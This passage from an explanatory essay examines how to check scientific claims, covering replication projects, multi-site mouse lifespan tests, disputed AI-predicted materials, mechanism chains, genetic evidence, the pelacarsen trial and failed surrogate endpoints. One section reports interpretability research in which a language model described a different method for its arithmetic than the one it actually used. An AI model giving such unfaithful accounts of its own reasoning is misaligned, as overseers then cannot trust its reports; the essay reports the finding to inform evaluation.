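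The median positive effect was also 85% smaller than in the original papers. If that much shrinkage applied to lifespan, a drug reported to lengthen a mouse's life by 20% would really lengthen it by 3%. Of the findings of no effect, 80% held up on a majority of five criteria, compared with 40% of the positive findings.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original result wrong, as Errington and colleagues point out. The replicating laboratory may have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on conditions that nobody recorded. The project also completed only about a quarter of the experiments it planned, and nobody knows how the rest would have turned out.

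The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Earlier research had reported benefits in this model, but none of the drugs worked when retested. Eight of the compounds also failed in clinical trials, which involved thousands of patients and cost millions.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative examined more ordinary research, drawn at random from papers published by Brazilian institutions between 1998 and 2017. It selected experiments that used one of three common methods, which were a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. It assigned each of 60 experiments to three laboratories, and the laboratories carried out 143 replications. A committee that couldn't see the results then rejected 53 of these for reasons such as departures from the protocol or too few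 samples, leaving 90 replications of 45 experiments.

Between 20% and 44% of the experiments were successfully replicated, depending on the criterion. The typical difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers but 8% in the replications. Some replications had too little statistical power because their measurements varied more than the laboratories had expected from the original papers. Among experiments with adequate power, the replication rate was 26% to 38%. The laboratories' results also differed considerably from each other, though less than they differed from the originals, so part of the problem is probably that the experiments are hard for any laboratory to repeat.

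The largest new results come from SCORE. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data, usually with samples large enough to detect the original effect almost every time. About 49% of the papers replicated by the usual standard, a significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Replication rates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success, so saying that a result "replicated" means little without the definition.

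Effects would shrink somewhat on replication even if every researcher were careful and honest. Journals mostly publish significant results, and a study is more likely to reach significance if luck has inflated its effect. An AI system that searches the literature for promising compounds will tend to pick the results most inflated by luck, because they look best. Anyone using a published effect to plan a trial should therefore first cut it by at least half.

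Passing a cheap check is also weak evidence that a claim will pass the expensive ones. The Center for Open Science reports that the different measures of credibility in SCORE were only weakly related to each other. People predicted with 76% to 78% accuracy which findings would replicate, while none of three automated methods predicted replication consistently. Human forecasts could therefore help in choosing which experiments to repeat first when there is money for only a few.

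### Testing lifespan drugs at three sites

The US National Institute on Aging funds the Interventions Testing Program, which tests whether drugs lengthen the lives of mice. Outside scientists propose the compounds, and the programme runs each experiment at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. All three sites mix the drug into the same food, follow the same protocol and measure how long the mice live.

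The mice come from a cross of four inbred strains, so each one is genetically different. This makes the results less likely to depend on the weaknesses of one strain. The programme also uses enough animals to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in average lifespan, even if one site's data are lost.

Rapamycin, a drug doctors give to transplant patients to prevent rejection, held up best. In 2009 the programme reported on mice that began taking it at 600 days old, well into middle age. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males, and treated mice lived longer at all three sites. In a second experiment, published in 2011, the mice started at nine months, and median lifespan rose by 18% in females and 10% in males.

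Earlier studies had found that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, lengthened the lives of yeast, worms and flies, and of mice on a high-fat diet. The programme gave it to mice on a normal diet at two doses and found no significant effect on survival in either sex. This doesn't refute the high-fat result, since those mice were obese and dying early. But it is strong evidence against the more exciting claim that resveratrol slows ageing in general, at least at these doses.

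Many other compounds have failed, including green tea extract and curcumin. Others have worked in only one sex. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, raised median lifespan by 14% in male mice but had no effect on lifespan in females, so testing only males would have given a misleading result.

The earlier prediction for compound X, a gain of at least 10% in three new laboratories by the end of 2028, is close to this design. A full lifespan experiment takes about three years. Starting with 600-day-old mice, as in the first rapamycin experiment, would shorten that to under two years. Measuring signs of slowed ageing in living mice could shorten it further, if those signs prove reliable.

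### Two claims of new materials

Checking a new material can be much faster, because the evidence is often a single file of measurements. Chemists identify a crystalline powder by X-ray diffraction. The crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. Chemists adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement, but more than one model can fit the same pattern.

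Disorder is a common source of confusion. In a crystal containing tantalum and chromium, the two metals may occupy separate positions in a regular arrangement or be scattered at random over the same positions. Computer predictions usually assume a regular arrangement because it is easier to calculate. A program can therefore predict a "new" ordered compound that turns out, when made, to be a disordered one chemists already know.

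The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix and heat powders and an algorithm to interpret the diffraction patterns. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, or 43 with some human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through all 43 and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In other cases, a known compound or a mixture of known compounds explained the pattern better. The A-Lab had identified a few compounds correctly, but other chemists had already reported them.

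Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material has to show that the proposed compound fits the data well, and better than the known compounds that could form from the same ingredients. The same principle applies to biology, where people who expect a drug to work may not look hard for a more ordinary explanation of their results.

The A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in a correction to their paper (*Author Correction*) that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand. The new analysis, which reviewers assessed, confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. The developers also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The two groups still disagree about how often the A-Lab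 made the intended material, but the developers no longer say that the products were new to science.

A robot that can reliably make a predicted compound is useful even if the compound is already known. But identification errors matter more as such laboratories speed up, because chemists can't keep up with re-examining every pattern. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

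The second case is MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. Its developers requested a material that strongly resists compression, with a bulk modulus (a measure of that resistance) of 200 gigapascals. The model generated TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The developers made a disordered version and measured its bulk modulus at 169 gigapascals.

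Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, downloaded the diffraction data that MatterGen's developers had posted online and fitted them again. The structure matched one that chemists solved in 1972 for a compound first reported in 1971. The two structures look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees. The old compound was in the reference set that the developers used to check for novelty, and ordered versions of it were in the training data.

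The original fit also set the thermal vibration of the atoms to zero, which is physically impossible. In this kind of fit, an error in the vibration setting distorts the estimated proportions of the metals. Juelsholt's fit was much closer to the data, with a misfit score of 1.5 instead of 3.6, where 1 is ideal. Its estimate for the metals in the powder was 43% tantalum and 57% chromium. MatterGen's proposed compound has 33% tantalum, and the compound from the 1970s has 50%. By this analysis, the developers had made something closer to the old compound than to the one they predicted.

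The word "new" is still open to some argument, because nobody had reported the exact proportions that MatterGen proposed. Juelsholt replies that the two metals were already known to mix in a continuous range of proportions, so another point in that range is a discovery only if it has some special value. The 50% compound has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, so the new proportions were not an improvement. Juelsholt concedes that the new estimate of the composition could be inaccurate, because the developers did not describe their instrument in enough detail.

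The developers had acknowledged the problem of disorder in their original paper, and Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing. An undated Microsoft page calls TaCr₂O₆ a novel material and does not address the criticism, but it may predate it. The check was possible only because the developers had published their data. It required no new experiment, only someone who knew the older literature and recognized that atoms cannot be motionless.

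### What replication leaves open

A result can replicate every time and still support the wrong conclusion. The cancer biology figures allow a rough estimate of how much a successful replication raises the probability that an effect is real. Suppose that every published effect is either real, with an 87% chance that a replication detects it, or absent, with a 2.5% chance that a replication finds it by luck. For 43% of replications to succeed, about 48% of the effects must be real. A successful replication then raises the probability that an effect is real from 48% to 97%. This estimate is generous, since many real effects are much smaller than the published ones.

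The same success is much weaker evidence that compound X reduces deaths in people. If that claim is true, the mouse effect is presumably real too, and a replication in mice has an 87% chance of succeeding. If the claim is false, the replication still has about a 42% chance, because many drugs that help mice do nothing for people. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 2, so a success raises the claim's probability from 2% to 4%. A failure would reduce it to about 0.5%. These figures assume that mouse lifespan experiments replicate about as often as cancer experiments, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

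Replicating an effect on a surrogate also doesn't show that the surrogate predicts the outcome it stands in for. Even if ten laboratories confirmed that X makes people's blood tests look younger, we would still need separate evidence that a younger-looking blood test means a longer life.

Repeated checks can share a mistake. In *Retraction* (2025), the journal PLOS One withdrew a computer study of a tick protein. The researchers had run each simulation three times to show that the results were reproducible, but the runs looked suspiciously similar. The corresponding author said this might be because they used the same settings, model and software. The editors concluded that the runs did not support the claim of reproducibility, though six of the researchers disagreed with the retraction.

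Databases can also share errors. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project, a database used to train MatterGen and similar models, wrongly lists one tantalum-chromium oxide as experimentally verified. The Cambridge crystallographic database it links to has the same error, so someone who checked both might take their agreement as confirmation.

AI checkers are at particular risk, because people can make as many copies of them as they like. Suppose a checker misses 20% of serious errors. Adding a second one with unrelated weaknesses would leave only 4% undetected. A second copy of the same model might miss exactly the same errors, which would leave 20%. Two different models can also fail together if they learned from the same flawed database, or if both see only a cleaned-up version of the data. (How well AI systems do as critics of an argument is a separate question.)

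The best way to avoid repeating an error is to change something that could have caused it, such as the instrument, the data source or the method of analysis. In the MatterGen case, Juelsholt suggests measuring the sample again on a well-aligned instrument with published specifications. That would do more to settle the sample's composition than repeated fits to the same data.

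## Checking the mechanism

Suppose three new laboratories confirm that compound X lengthens the lives of mice. The next step is to find out why, because X should help a 60-year-old only if it acts on some process that mice and people share. For example, mice often live longer when they eat less, so a compound that merely spoiled the taste of their food could lengthen their lives in every replication and still do nothing for people.

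### Writing the mechanism as a chain

A proposed mechanism is easier to test as a chain in which each link leads to the next. An AI system's explanation of X might come down to this:

1. A daily 50 mg tablet gets enough X into the tissues to block its target protein.
2. With that protein blocked, cells clear out damaged proteins faster.
3. Faster clearance slows the deterioration of the heart, blood vessels and immune system.
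4. Slower deterioration cuts deaths among people in their sixties by 15%.
5. X does no other harm large enough to cancel the benefit.

If a proposed mechanism has five independent links, each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The explanation as a whole is probably wrong, even though each link is probably right. For the whole explanation to be 80% likely, each link would have to be about 96% likely.

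The links usually aren't independent. One mouse study may support both the second and the third, so both are likely to be true or false together, and the probability that the whole chain holds is then above 33%. The checker can instead estimate how likely each link is if all the earlier ones hold. Multiplying those probabilities is correct whether or not the links are independent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the links in a proposed mechanism gives the probability that this explanation is right, which is different from the probability that the treatment works. Doctors had prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the mechanism, since ten links at 80% each give 11%.

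The base rate helps check the probabilities assigned to the links. Based on similar claims, the starting probability for X was 2%, and five equally likely links multiply to 2% when each is about 46% likely. Someone who assigns 80% to every link of a typical proposal is probably overconfident or has left out a link.

### Testing each link

| Test | What researchers do | Result that counts against the explanation |
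|---|---|---|
| Target engagement | Measure the target protein's activity in volunteers who take X | 50 mg barely changes it |
| Dose–response | Compare several doses | The effect keeps growing after X has fully blocked the protein |
| Withdrawal | Stop X and keep measuring | Clearance stays fast long after the protein recovers |
| Another route | Delete the target's gene in mice, or block the protein with an unrelated drug | The mice live no longer than usual |
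| Negative control | Give X to mice that lack the target | They live longer anyway |
| Off-target search | Test X against hundreds of other proteins | X blocks a different protein at a lower dose |

Taking people off X is a good test of the second link but a poor test of the third, because repaired tissue might stay healthy for years afterward.

The cancer drug iniparib shows why researchers should check target engagement first. Its developers believed it blocked PARP, an enzyme that helps cells repair DNA, and a Phase II trial in breast cancer suggested that patients who took it lived longer. The drug failed in Phase III in 2011. Laboratory work then showed that it hardly blocked PARP, so the Phase III trial had provided almost no evidence about whether blocking PARP helps. Other drugs that do block the enzyme later won approval.

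Mistakes about how a drug works aren't rare. Lin, Giuliano and colleagues used gene editing to delete the supposed targets of several cancer drugs from tumour cells, and the drugs killed the cells just as well (*Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs undergoing clinical trials*, 2019). Morgan and colleagues reviewed 44 of Pfizer's Phase II programmes and found that in 43%, nobody could tell whether the trial had properly tested the mechanism (*Can the flow of medicines be improved?*, 2012).

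These tests are better at ruling out claims than at confirming them. Suppose X has a 95% chance of passing the engagement test in volunteers if the claim about mortality is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. A pass then raises the claim's probability from 2% to about 3%, while a failure lowers it to about 0.3%. Many drugs reach their targets without helping patients. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of all drug failures to lack of efficacy and about a quarter to safety problems.

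### Inherited variants as natural experiments

The third and fourth links are the hardest to test, because they concern what happens in people over decades. Mendelian randomisation is a way to get some evidence about such links without waiting. It uses inherited gene variants to estimate the effect of a lifelong change in a biomarker, and it has four steps:

1. Find a variant that changes the biomarker. Some people inherit a broken copy of the gene for PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL cholesterol from the blood, and so have low LDL all their lives.
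2. Treat inheritance as a lottery. Each parent passes on one of two copies of a gene by chance, so carriers and non-carriers should be alike on average in diet, income and everything else.
3. Compare how often the two groups get the disease.
4. Divide the difference in disease (as a logarithm) by the difference in the biomarker, which gives an effect per unit.

For example, if a variant lowers a blood fat by 20 mg/dL and carriers have 0.887 times the usual odds of heart disease, the natural logarithm of that odds ratio is −0.12. For each 10 mg/dL reduction, the logarithm is half that, −0.06, which corresponds to 0.942 times the usual odds.

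The method rests on three assumptions. The variant must change the biomarker, which is easy to check. It must also be unrelated to other causes of the disease. This can fail if, for example, the variant is more common in an ethnic group that also has worse healthcare. Finally, it must affect the disease only through the biomarker. Many genes do several things, so researchers look for agreement among variants in different genes, or use variants in the gene for the protein that a drug would block.

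People with high LDL have more heart attacks and people with high HDL have fewer, so for years lowering LDL and raising HDL both seemed reasonable ways to prevent them. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) used this method to test both ideas. Genetic variants that raise LDL also raised the risk of a heart attack, by more than observational studies would suggest. A variant that raises HDL by about 5.5 mg/dL should have cut heart attacks by 13% if HDL were protective, but carriers had the same risk as everyone else.

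The results of drug trials mostly match the genetic evidence. Statins and PCSK9 inhibitors lower LDL and prevent heart attacks, while torcetrapib raised HDL and increased deaths. But torcetrapib failed in 2006, six years before the genetic study was published, so the study explained that failure only after it had happened.

A 60-year-old born with low LDL has had 60 more years of low LDL than someone who starts a drug at that age. The drug can slow new damage to the arteries but may not reverse much of the existing damage. The body may also adapt to a genetic variant from before birth in ways that it doesn't adapt to a drug. *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease* (Burgess et al., 2018) found that each 10 mg/dL of inherited LDL reduction was associated with 14.5% lower odds of coronary heart disease, which compounds to about 45% for 39 mg/dL (1 mmol/L). In trials, statins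 reduced major vascular events by about 22% for the same drop in LDL over roughly five years. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40% of the lifelong effect.

Starting treatment late can still reduce cardiovascular risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) summarises a trial of a PCSK9 inhibitor in people with a median age of 66. Over 4.6 years, 6.2% of the treated group had a heart attack or stroke or died of coronary disease, compared with 8.0% of the placebo group (hazard ratio 0.75).

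### How much genetic support is worth

A drug has genetic support when variants in its target's gene are associated with the disease it is meant to treat. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to the market. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from single-gene diseases, where researchers usually know which gene is responsible.

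Newer work mostly gives similar figures. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* puts the ratio at 2.76. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the 2024 analysis with their own software and got 2.63, but the ratio fell to 1.52 when they replaced the commercial trial database with a large pool of public registries. It fell partly because a larger share of programmes in the pooled data count as successes, which limits how high the ratio can go. The pooled data also match drugs to diseases less precisely. With the commercial data, single-gene evidence gave a higher ratio (4.39) than ordinary genetic associations (1.94), but the pooled data reversed that order.

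Most of the genetic support in these studies emerged after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore says it is unclear how much choosing a target by its genetics improves the odds. But King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that single-gene evidence predicted later successes. Minikel and colleagues also ignored the direction of the effect, since most databases don't record it, so a drug that blocks a protein could count as supported even if the genetics suggested that people need more of it.

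The ratio applies to drugs that have already reached human trials, so it is of little use for judging a gene that an AI system picks from a list of associations. In type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that marketed drugs targeted 4 of 19 genes behind single-gene forms of the disease, compared with 1 of 217 genes known before 2020 only from broader association studies.

If genetic evidence of this kind linked X's target to longer life, multiplying the 2% by 1.5 to 2.6 would raise it to between 3% and 5%. Even that range is generous, because the ratios describe drug approval for a disease, and nobody has measured them for deaths from all causes.

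### Pelacarsen and lipoprotein(a)

In November 2026 a large trial tested a prediction from genetics. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle whose level in the blood depends mostly on one gene. According to CNN's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors* (2026), people with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as those with the lowest. Researchers think Lp(a) promotes clotting and inflammation, which offered a plausible mechanism. Novartis's drug pelacarsen stops the body from making a protein that Lp(a) needs.

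The Lp(a)HORIZON trial gave monthly injections of pelacarsen or placebo to people with high Lp(a) and cardiovascular disease, most of whom had had a heart attack. *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports the results for 8,322 patients with an average age of 59.7. Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by 78%. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of the pelacarsen group and 12.1% of the placebo group died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack, stroke or urgent artery procedure (hazard ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15).

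Burgess and colleagues found 5.8% lower odds of coronary disease for each 10 mg/dL of inherited Lp(a) reduction, which gives a rough genetic prediction for pelacarsen. The drug lowered Lp(a) by about 68 mg/dL compared with placebo (converted from the trial's units), and a lifelong difference of that size would lower the odds by about 33%. If a drug started at age 60 delivers 40% of the lifelong effect, as with LDL, the predicted reduction is 15%.

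The trial's confidence interval rules out an effect above 10%. The trial also had enough events to be informative. *What's on the HORIZON with Lp(a)* (Blaha, 2026) gives the target as 993, and 1,014 patients had an event. About 35% of the pelacarsen group stopped the injections early, which would weaken a real effect. But even if that cut the predicted effect to 12%, a result this poor would occur in only about 1 in 100 trials.

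NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) lists several possible explanations from cardiologists:

- **Lp(a) may be only a marker** of some other cause. This would mean that the genetic studies broke the third assumption, perhaps because the variants do something besides changing the level of Lp(a).
- **Treatment may have come too late or been too short.** LDL-lowering worked in older people over a similar period, which counts against this, though the patients in that trial had not yet had a heart attack or stroke.
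- **Patients may have needed higher Lp(a) to benefit.** The trial gives this little support, because the hazard ratio was 1.00 among those who started at 90 mg/dL or more.
- **Other treatment may have left little to gain.** Nearly 78% of the patients were taking high-intensity statins.
- **Pelacarsen itself may be at fault.**

Trials of other drugs will test the last explanation, just as blocking X's target with an unrelated drug would. Lepodisiran uses a different technique from pelacarsen and has lowered Lp(a) by more than 90%. Its outcome trial has around 17,300 participants, according to ConsultantLive. If that trial fails too, pelacarsen itself is probably not the problem. Finding out whether Lp(a) is only a marker or treatment came too late would take a trial in younger people and many more years.

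Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, told CNN that doctors had "uniformly expected" a good result. The evidence justified less confidence. Phase III drugs succeed 58% of the time, and Kostiuk and colleagues found that genetic support multiplies that rate by about 1.26. This gives a genetically supported drug about a 73% chance of success, so it should still fail about one time in four. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) still urges people to have their Lp(a) measured. This is consistent with the result, because a marker can help predict heart attacks even if lowering it doesn't prevent them.

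### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

Philosophers of medicine disagree about how much a mechanism should count. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a causal claim normally takes both a correlation and a mechanism. A correlation could come from a hidden third factor, and a real mechanism could be too weak to matter or be cancelled out by another. The Russo–Williamson thesis fits the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in the 1840s that handwashing sharply reduced deaths on a maternity ward. Many doctors rejected the finding, partly because Semmelweis had no mechanism they accepted.

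Critics can reply that those doctors were wrong, and that women died as a result. Jeremy Howick argues in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine* (2011) that good comparative trials can establish that a treatment works even when nobody knows how, as with aspirin before 1971. He also collects cases in which a plausible mechanism misled people. From the 1950s the paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. But sleeping on the front raised the risk of cot death. Gilbert and colleagues (2005) estimated that a proper review of the evidence available in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK alone. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats seemed sensible too, until the CAST trial found that they increased deaths.

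The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms when the chain has no gaps and allows for the body's complexity. Russo and Williamson want evidence that a mechanism exists, not just a plausible account of one. Spock had no evidence that babies on their backs choked more often. On either view, the claim about X is not established until somebody compares death rates in people who do and don't take it.

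There is still disagreement about how much a well-tested mechanism should raise the odds that a claim is true before the claim itself can be tested. Past cases suggest a modest amount. Lp(a) had a correlation, a proposed mechanism and genetic evidence, and the drug still failed. This is consistent with Russo and Williamson, who say that evidence of both correlation and mechanism is needed, but not that it is always enough.

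### When a mechanism can stand in for a large trial

The US drug regulator, the FDA, is prepared to rely heavily on mechanism when it assesses treatments tailored to very rare genetic diseases, some of which have so few patients that a randomised trial is impossible. In February 2026 it published draft guidance on a Plausible Mechanism Framework for these treatments, which are mainly gene editing and drugs that act on RNA. In the best-known case, doctors took about six months to design a personalised gene-editing treatment for KJ Muldoon, a baby with a life-threatening liver enzyme deficiency, and gave him the first dose in early 2025.

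The framework asks developers to:

- identify the specific genetic abnormality that causes the disease;
- aim the treatment at that abnormality or at its immediate biological effects;
- document how the disease progresses in untreated patients;
- confirm that the treatment reached its target or made the intended edit;
- show that patients improve.

The FDA issued the document as a draft for public comment. FDA guidance sets out the agency's thinking but isn't legally binding, and it can't change the legal requirement for substantial evidence that a drug works. Developers would also have to keep following patients after approval, partly to check for unintended edits and fading benefits.

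A well-understood mechanism justifies less confidence in an ageing drug than in a treatment for a single-gene disease. In a single-gene disease, researchers already know that the fault causes the illness, so the middle of the causal chain is close to certain. Most of the doubt is about delivery, safety and whether treatment comes in time. Ageing has no single known cause, and each proposed cause adds uncertain links to the chain.

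The other difference is how much evidence one patient provides. If untreated children with a disease nearly always get worse, a treated child who gets better is strong evidence that the treatment works. With compound X, about 88% of people would survive ten years if the claim is true, and 86% if X does nothing. One person's survival is therefore very weak evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.02.

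### Whether an AI's explanation reflects its prediction

An AI system that proposes a scientific claim will usually supply a mechanism if someone asks for one, but that explanation may have little to do with how the system arrived at the claim. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example in which a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

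The answer, 95, was still correct, and a mechanism for X could likewise be true even if it played no part in the prediction. Laboratory tests of the links can determine whether the mechanism is true without looking inside the model. But if the system picked X because its name often appears near the word "longevity" in abstracts, a fluent account of protein clearance adds no evidence. One quick check is to ask the same system, in a new session, to explain why X would raise mortality. If that explanation is just as detailed and convincing, neither explanation should change anyone's estimate much.

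Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, can sometimes show what a prediction depends on. In January 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente described work on Pleiades, a model trained on fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. Pleiades could help to detect Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments to do this, which suggested a new kind of biomarker. They then built a simpler classifier based on fragment length, which also worked in a separate group of patients.

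The researchers turned what they found into a hypothesis and tested it on new data, which is much better than asking a model to explain itself. It is still a hypothesis about detecting Alzheimer's. Fragment lengths can also depend on how a clinic stores and processes blood, so other laboratories should check that samples from patients and healthy people were handled the same way. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show what causes the disease or that changing the fragments would help anyone.

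## How surrogate endpoints have failed in medicine

Suppose volunteers take compound X for a year, and a blood protein that normally rises with age falls instead. People with low levels of this protein tend to live longer. Doctors have often been wrong when they used this kind of evidence to draw conclusions like "X will lengthen lives".

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, Fleming and DeMets (1996) collected cases from heart disease, cancer, HIV and osteoporosis, and summed up the problem as "A correlate does not a surrogate make." A biomarker can predict who will die without showing whether a treatment that changes it will save lives.

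### Three ways to fail

Fleming and DeMets drew the possible failures as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects. They come down to three structures:

1. The surrogate is off the causal path. One arrow runs from the disease to the surrogate and another from the disease to the outcome, but none runs from the surrogate to the outcome. Smokers' yellow fingers go with lung cancer in this way, and scrubbing them prevents nothing.
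2. The surrogate is on only one of several paths. An arrow runs from the disease through the surrogate to the outcome, but other arrows go around it. The treatment blocks the first path and leaves the others open.
3. The treatment affects the outcome by a route that misses the surrogate. An extra arrow runs from the treatment to the outcome, and it can carry harm or benefit.

Fleming and DeMets split the third structure in two, depending on whether the missed route is part of the disease or a separate effect of the treatment. They think unintended effects of the treatment are usually the most plausible explanation for a failure.

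A trial's result helps narrow down which structure applies. In the first, improving the surrogate achieves nothing, and in the second it does less good than people hoped. If the treatment does harm and the result isn't due to chance, the third must be involved. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a surrogate that tracks good outcomes but still does harm. Several structures can apply to one drug, and Fleming and DeMets describe their explanations of individual cases as speculation.

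### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

HDL cholesterol probably does not itself affect the risk of heart disease, but the genetic evidence for this came too late to inform the development of torcetrapib. The drug blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. It raised HDL and lowered LDL, which looked like a double benefit. Daniel Rader, senior author on the first published paper about the drug, told the journal JCI that there had been legitimate doubts about whether it would work, but he had not expected it to cause harm.

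*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports the ILLUMINATE trial of 15,067 people. Everyone took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but according to NEJM Clinician it ended after a median of 550 days. The torcetrapib group had 25% more cardiovascular events and a 58% higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

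Even if HDL didn't matter, torcetrapib should still have done some good by lowering LDL. This suggests that the drug harmed patients in some other way. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) notes that blood pressure had already risen in Phase II trials.

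Barter and colleagues couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Later trials of three other CETP blockers make that less likely, because none found an increase in deaths. One of them, anacetrapib, reduced major coronary events by 9% in the REVEAL trial of about 30,000 people (2017). Anacetrapib roughly doubled HDL, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol by enough to explain a benefit of that size.

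### CD4 counts and bone density

HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and people with few of them are at high risk of AIDS. In the early 1990s it seemed reasonable to judge HIV drugs by whether they raised the CD4 count. The Concorde trial assigned 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms to take the drug zidovudine either immediately or once symptoms appeared. Over three years, the immediate group kept an average of 30 to 35 more CD4 cells per cubic millimetre. But 175 people in that group developed AIDS or a related illness or died, compared with 171 in the deferred group. The immediate group also had more deaths, 95 against 76.

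Fleming and DeMets looked at 16 large trials of HIV drugs. The CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in 6 of the 8 in which it didn't. An improved count had a likelihood ratio of only 7/6, or about 1.2. The number of trials is small, but someone who thought a drug had a 50% chance of working should have raised that to no more than about 54% after seeing the count improve. The CD4 count probably reflected only part of what the virus does, and zidovudine taken alone affected the count only modestly.

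In osteoporosis, low bone density predicts fractures, and sodium fluoride makes the body form new bone. Doctors prescribed it widely, although the FDA had not approved it for this use. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial in which Riggs and colleagues gave fluoride or a placebo to 202 women with osteoporosis and spinal fractures. Over four years, fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. The fluoride group had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the fluoride group had three times as many fractures elsewhere, 72 compared with 24.

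A bone's strength depends on its quality as well as its density. The new bone was probably brittle, and density in the shaft of the forearm fell by 4%. So fluoride strengthened bone in one way while apparently weakening it in another, which also makes it an example of the third structure. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density lumbar spine*, which reviews several trials, also found more fractures outside the spine.

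In the Fracture Intervention Trial (1996), another osteoporosis drug, alendronate, raised spinal bone density by only about 6% relative to placebo but cut the share of women with new spinal fractures from 15% to 8%. Ranking the two drugs by bone density would have put the less effective one first.

### Heart rhythm drugs

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These people are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems. The drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress the extra beats, and the FDA approved them for people with life-threatening or severe rhythm disturbances. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, before any trial had tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

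The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in people with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could enter the randomised part, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. About three quarters of the 2,309 recruits met this threshold and were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

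The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gives results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, so the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5. The final count was 63 deaths on the drugs and 26 on placebo. A later phase of the trial tested moricizine and also ended early because of extra deaths.

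These patients had all responded well to the drugs, so a weak effect on the surrogate can't explain the result. The usual explanation is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged heart muscle, but the investigators described the mechanism as unknown.

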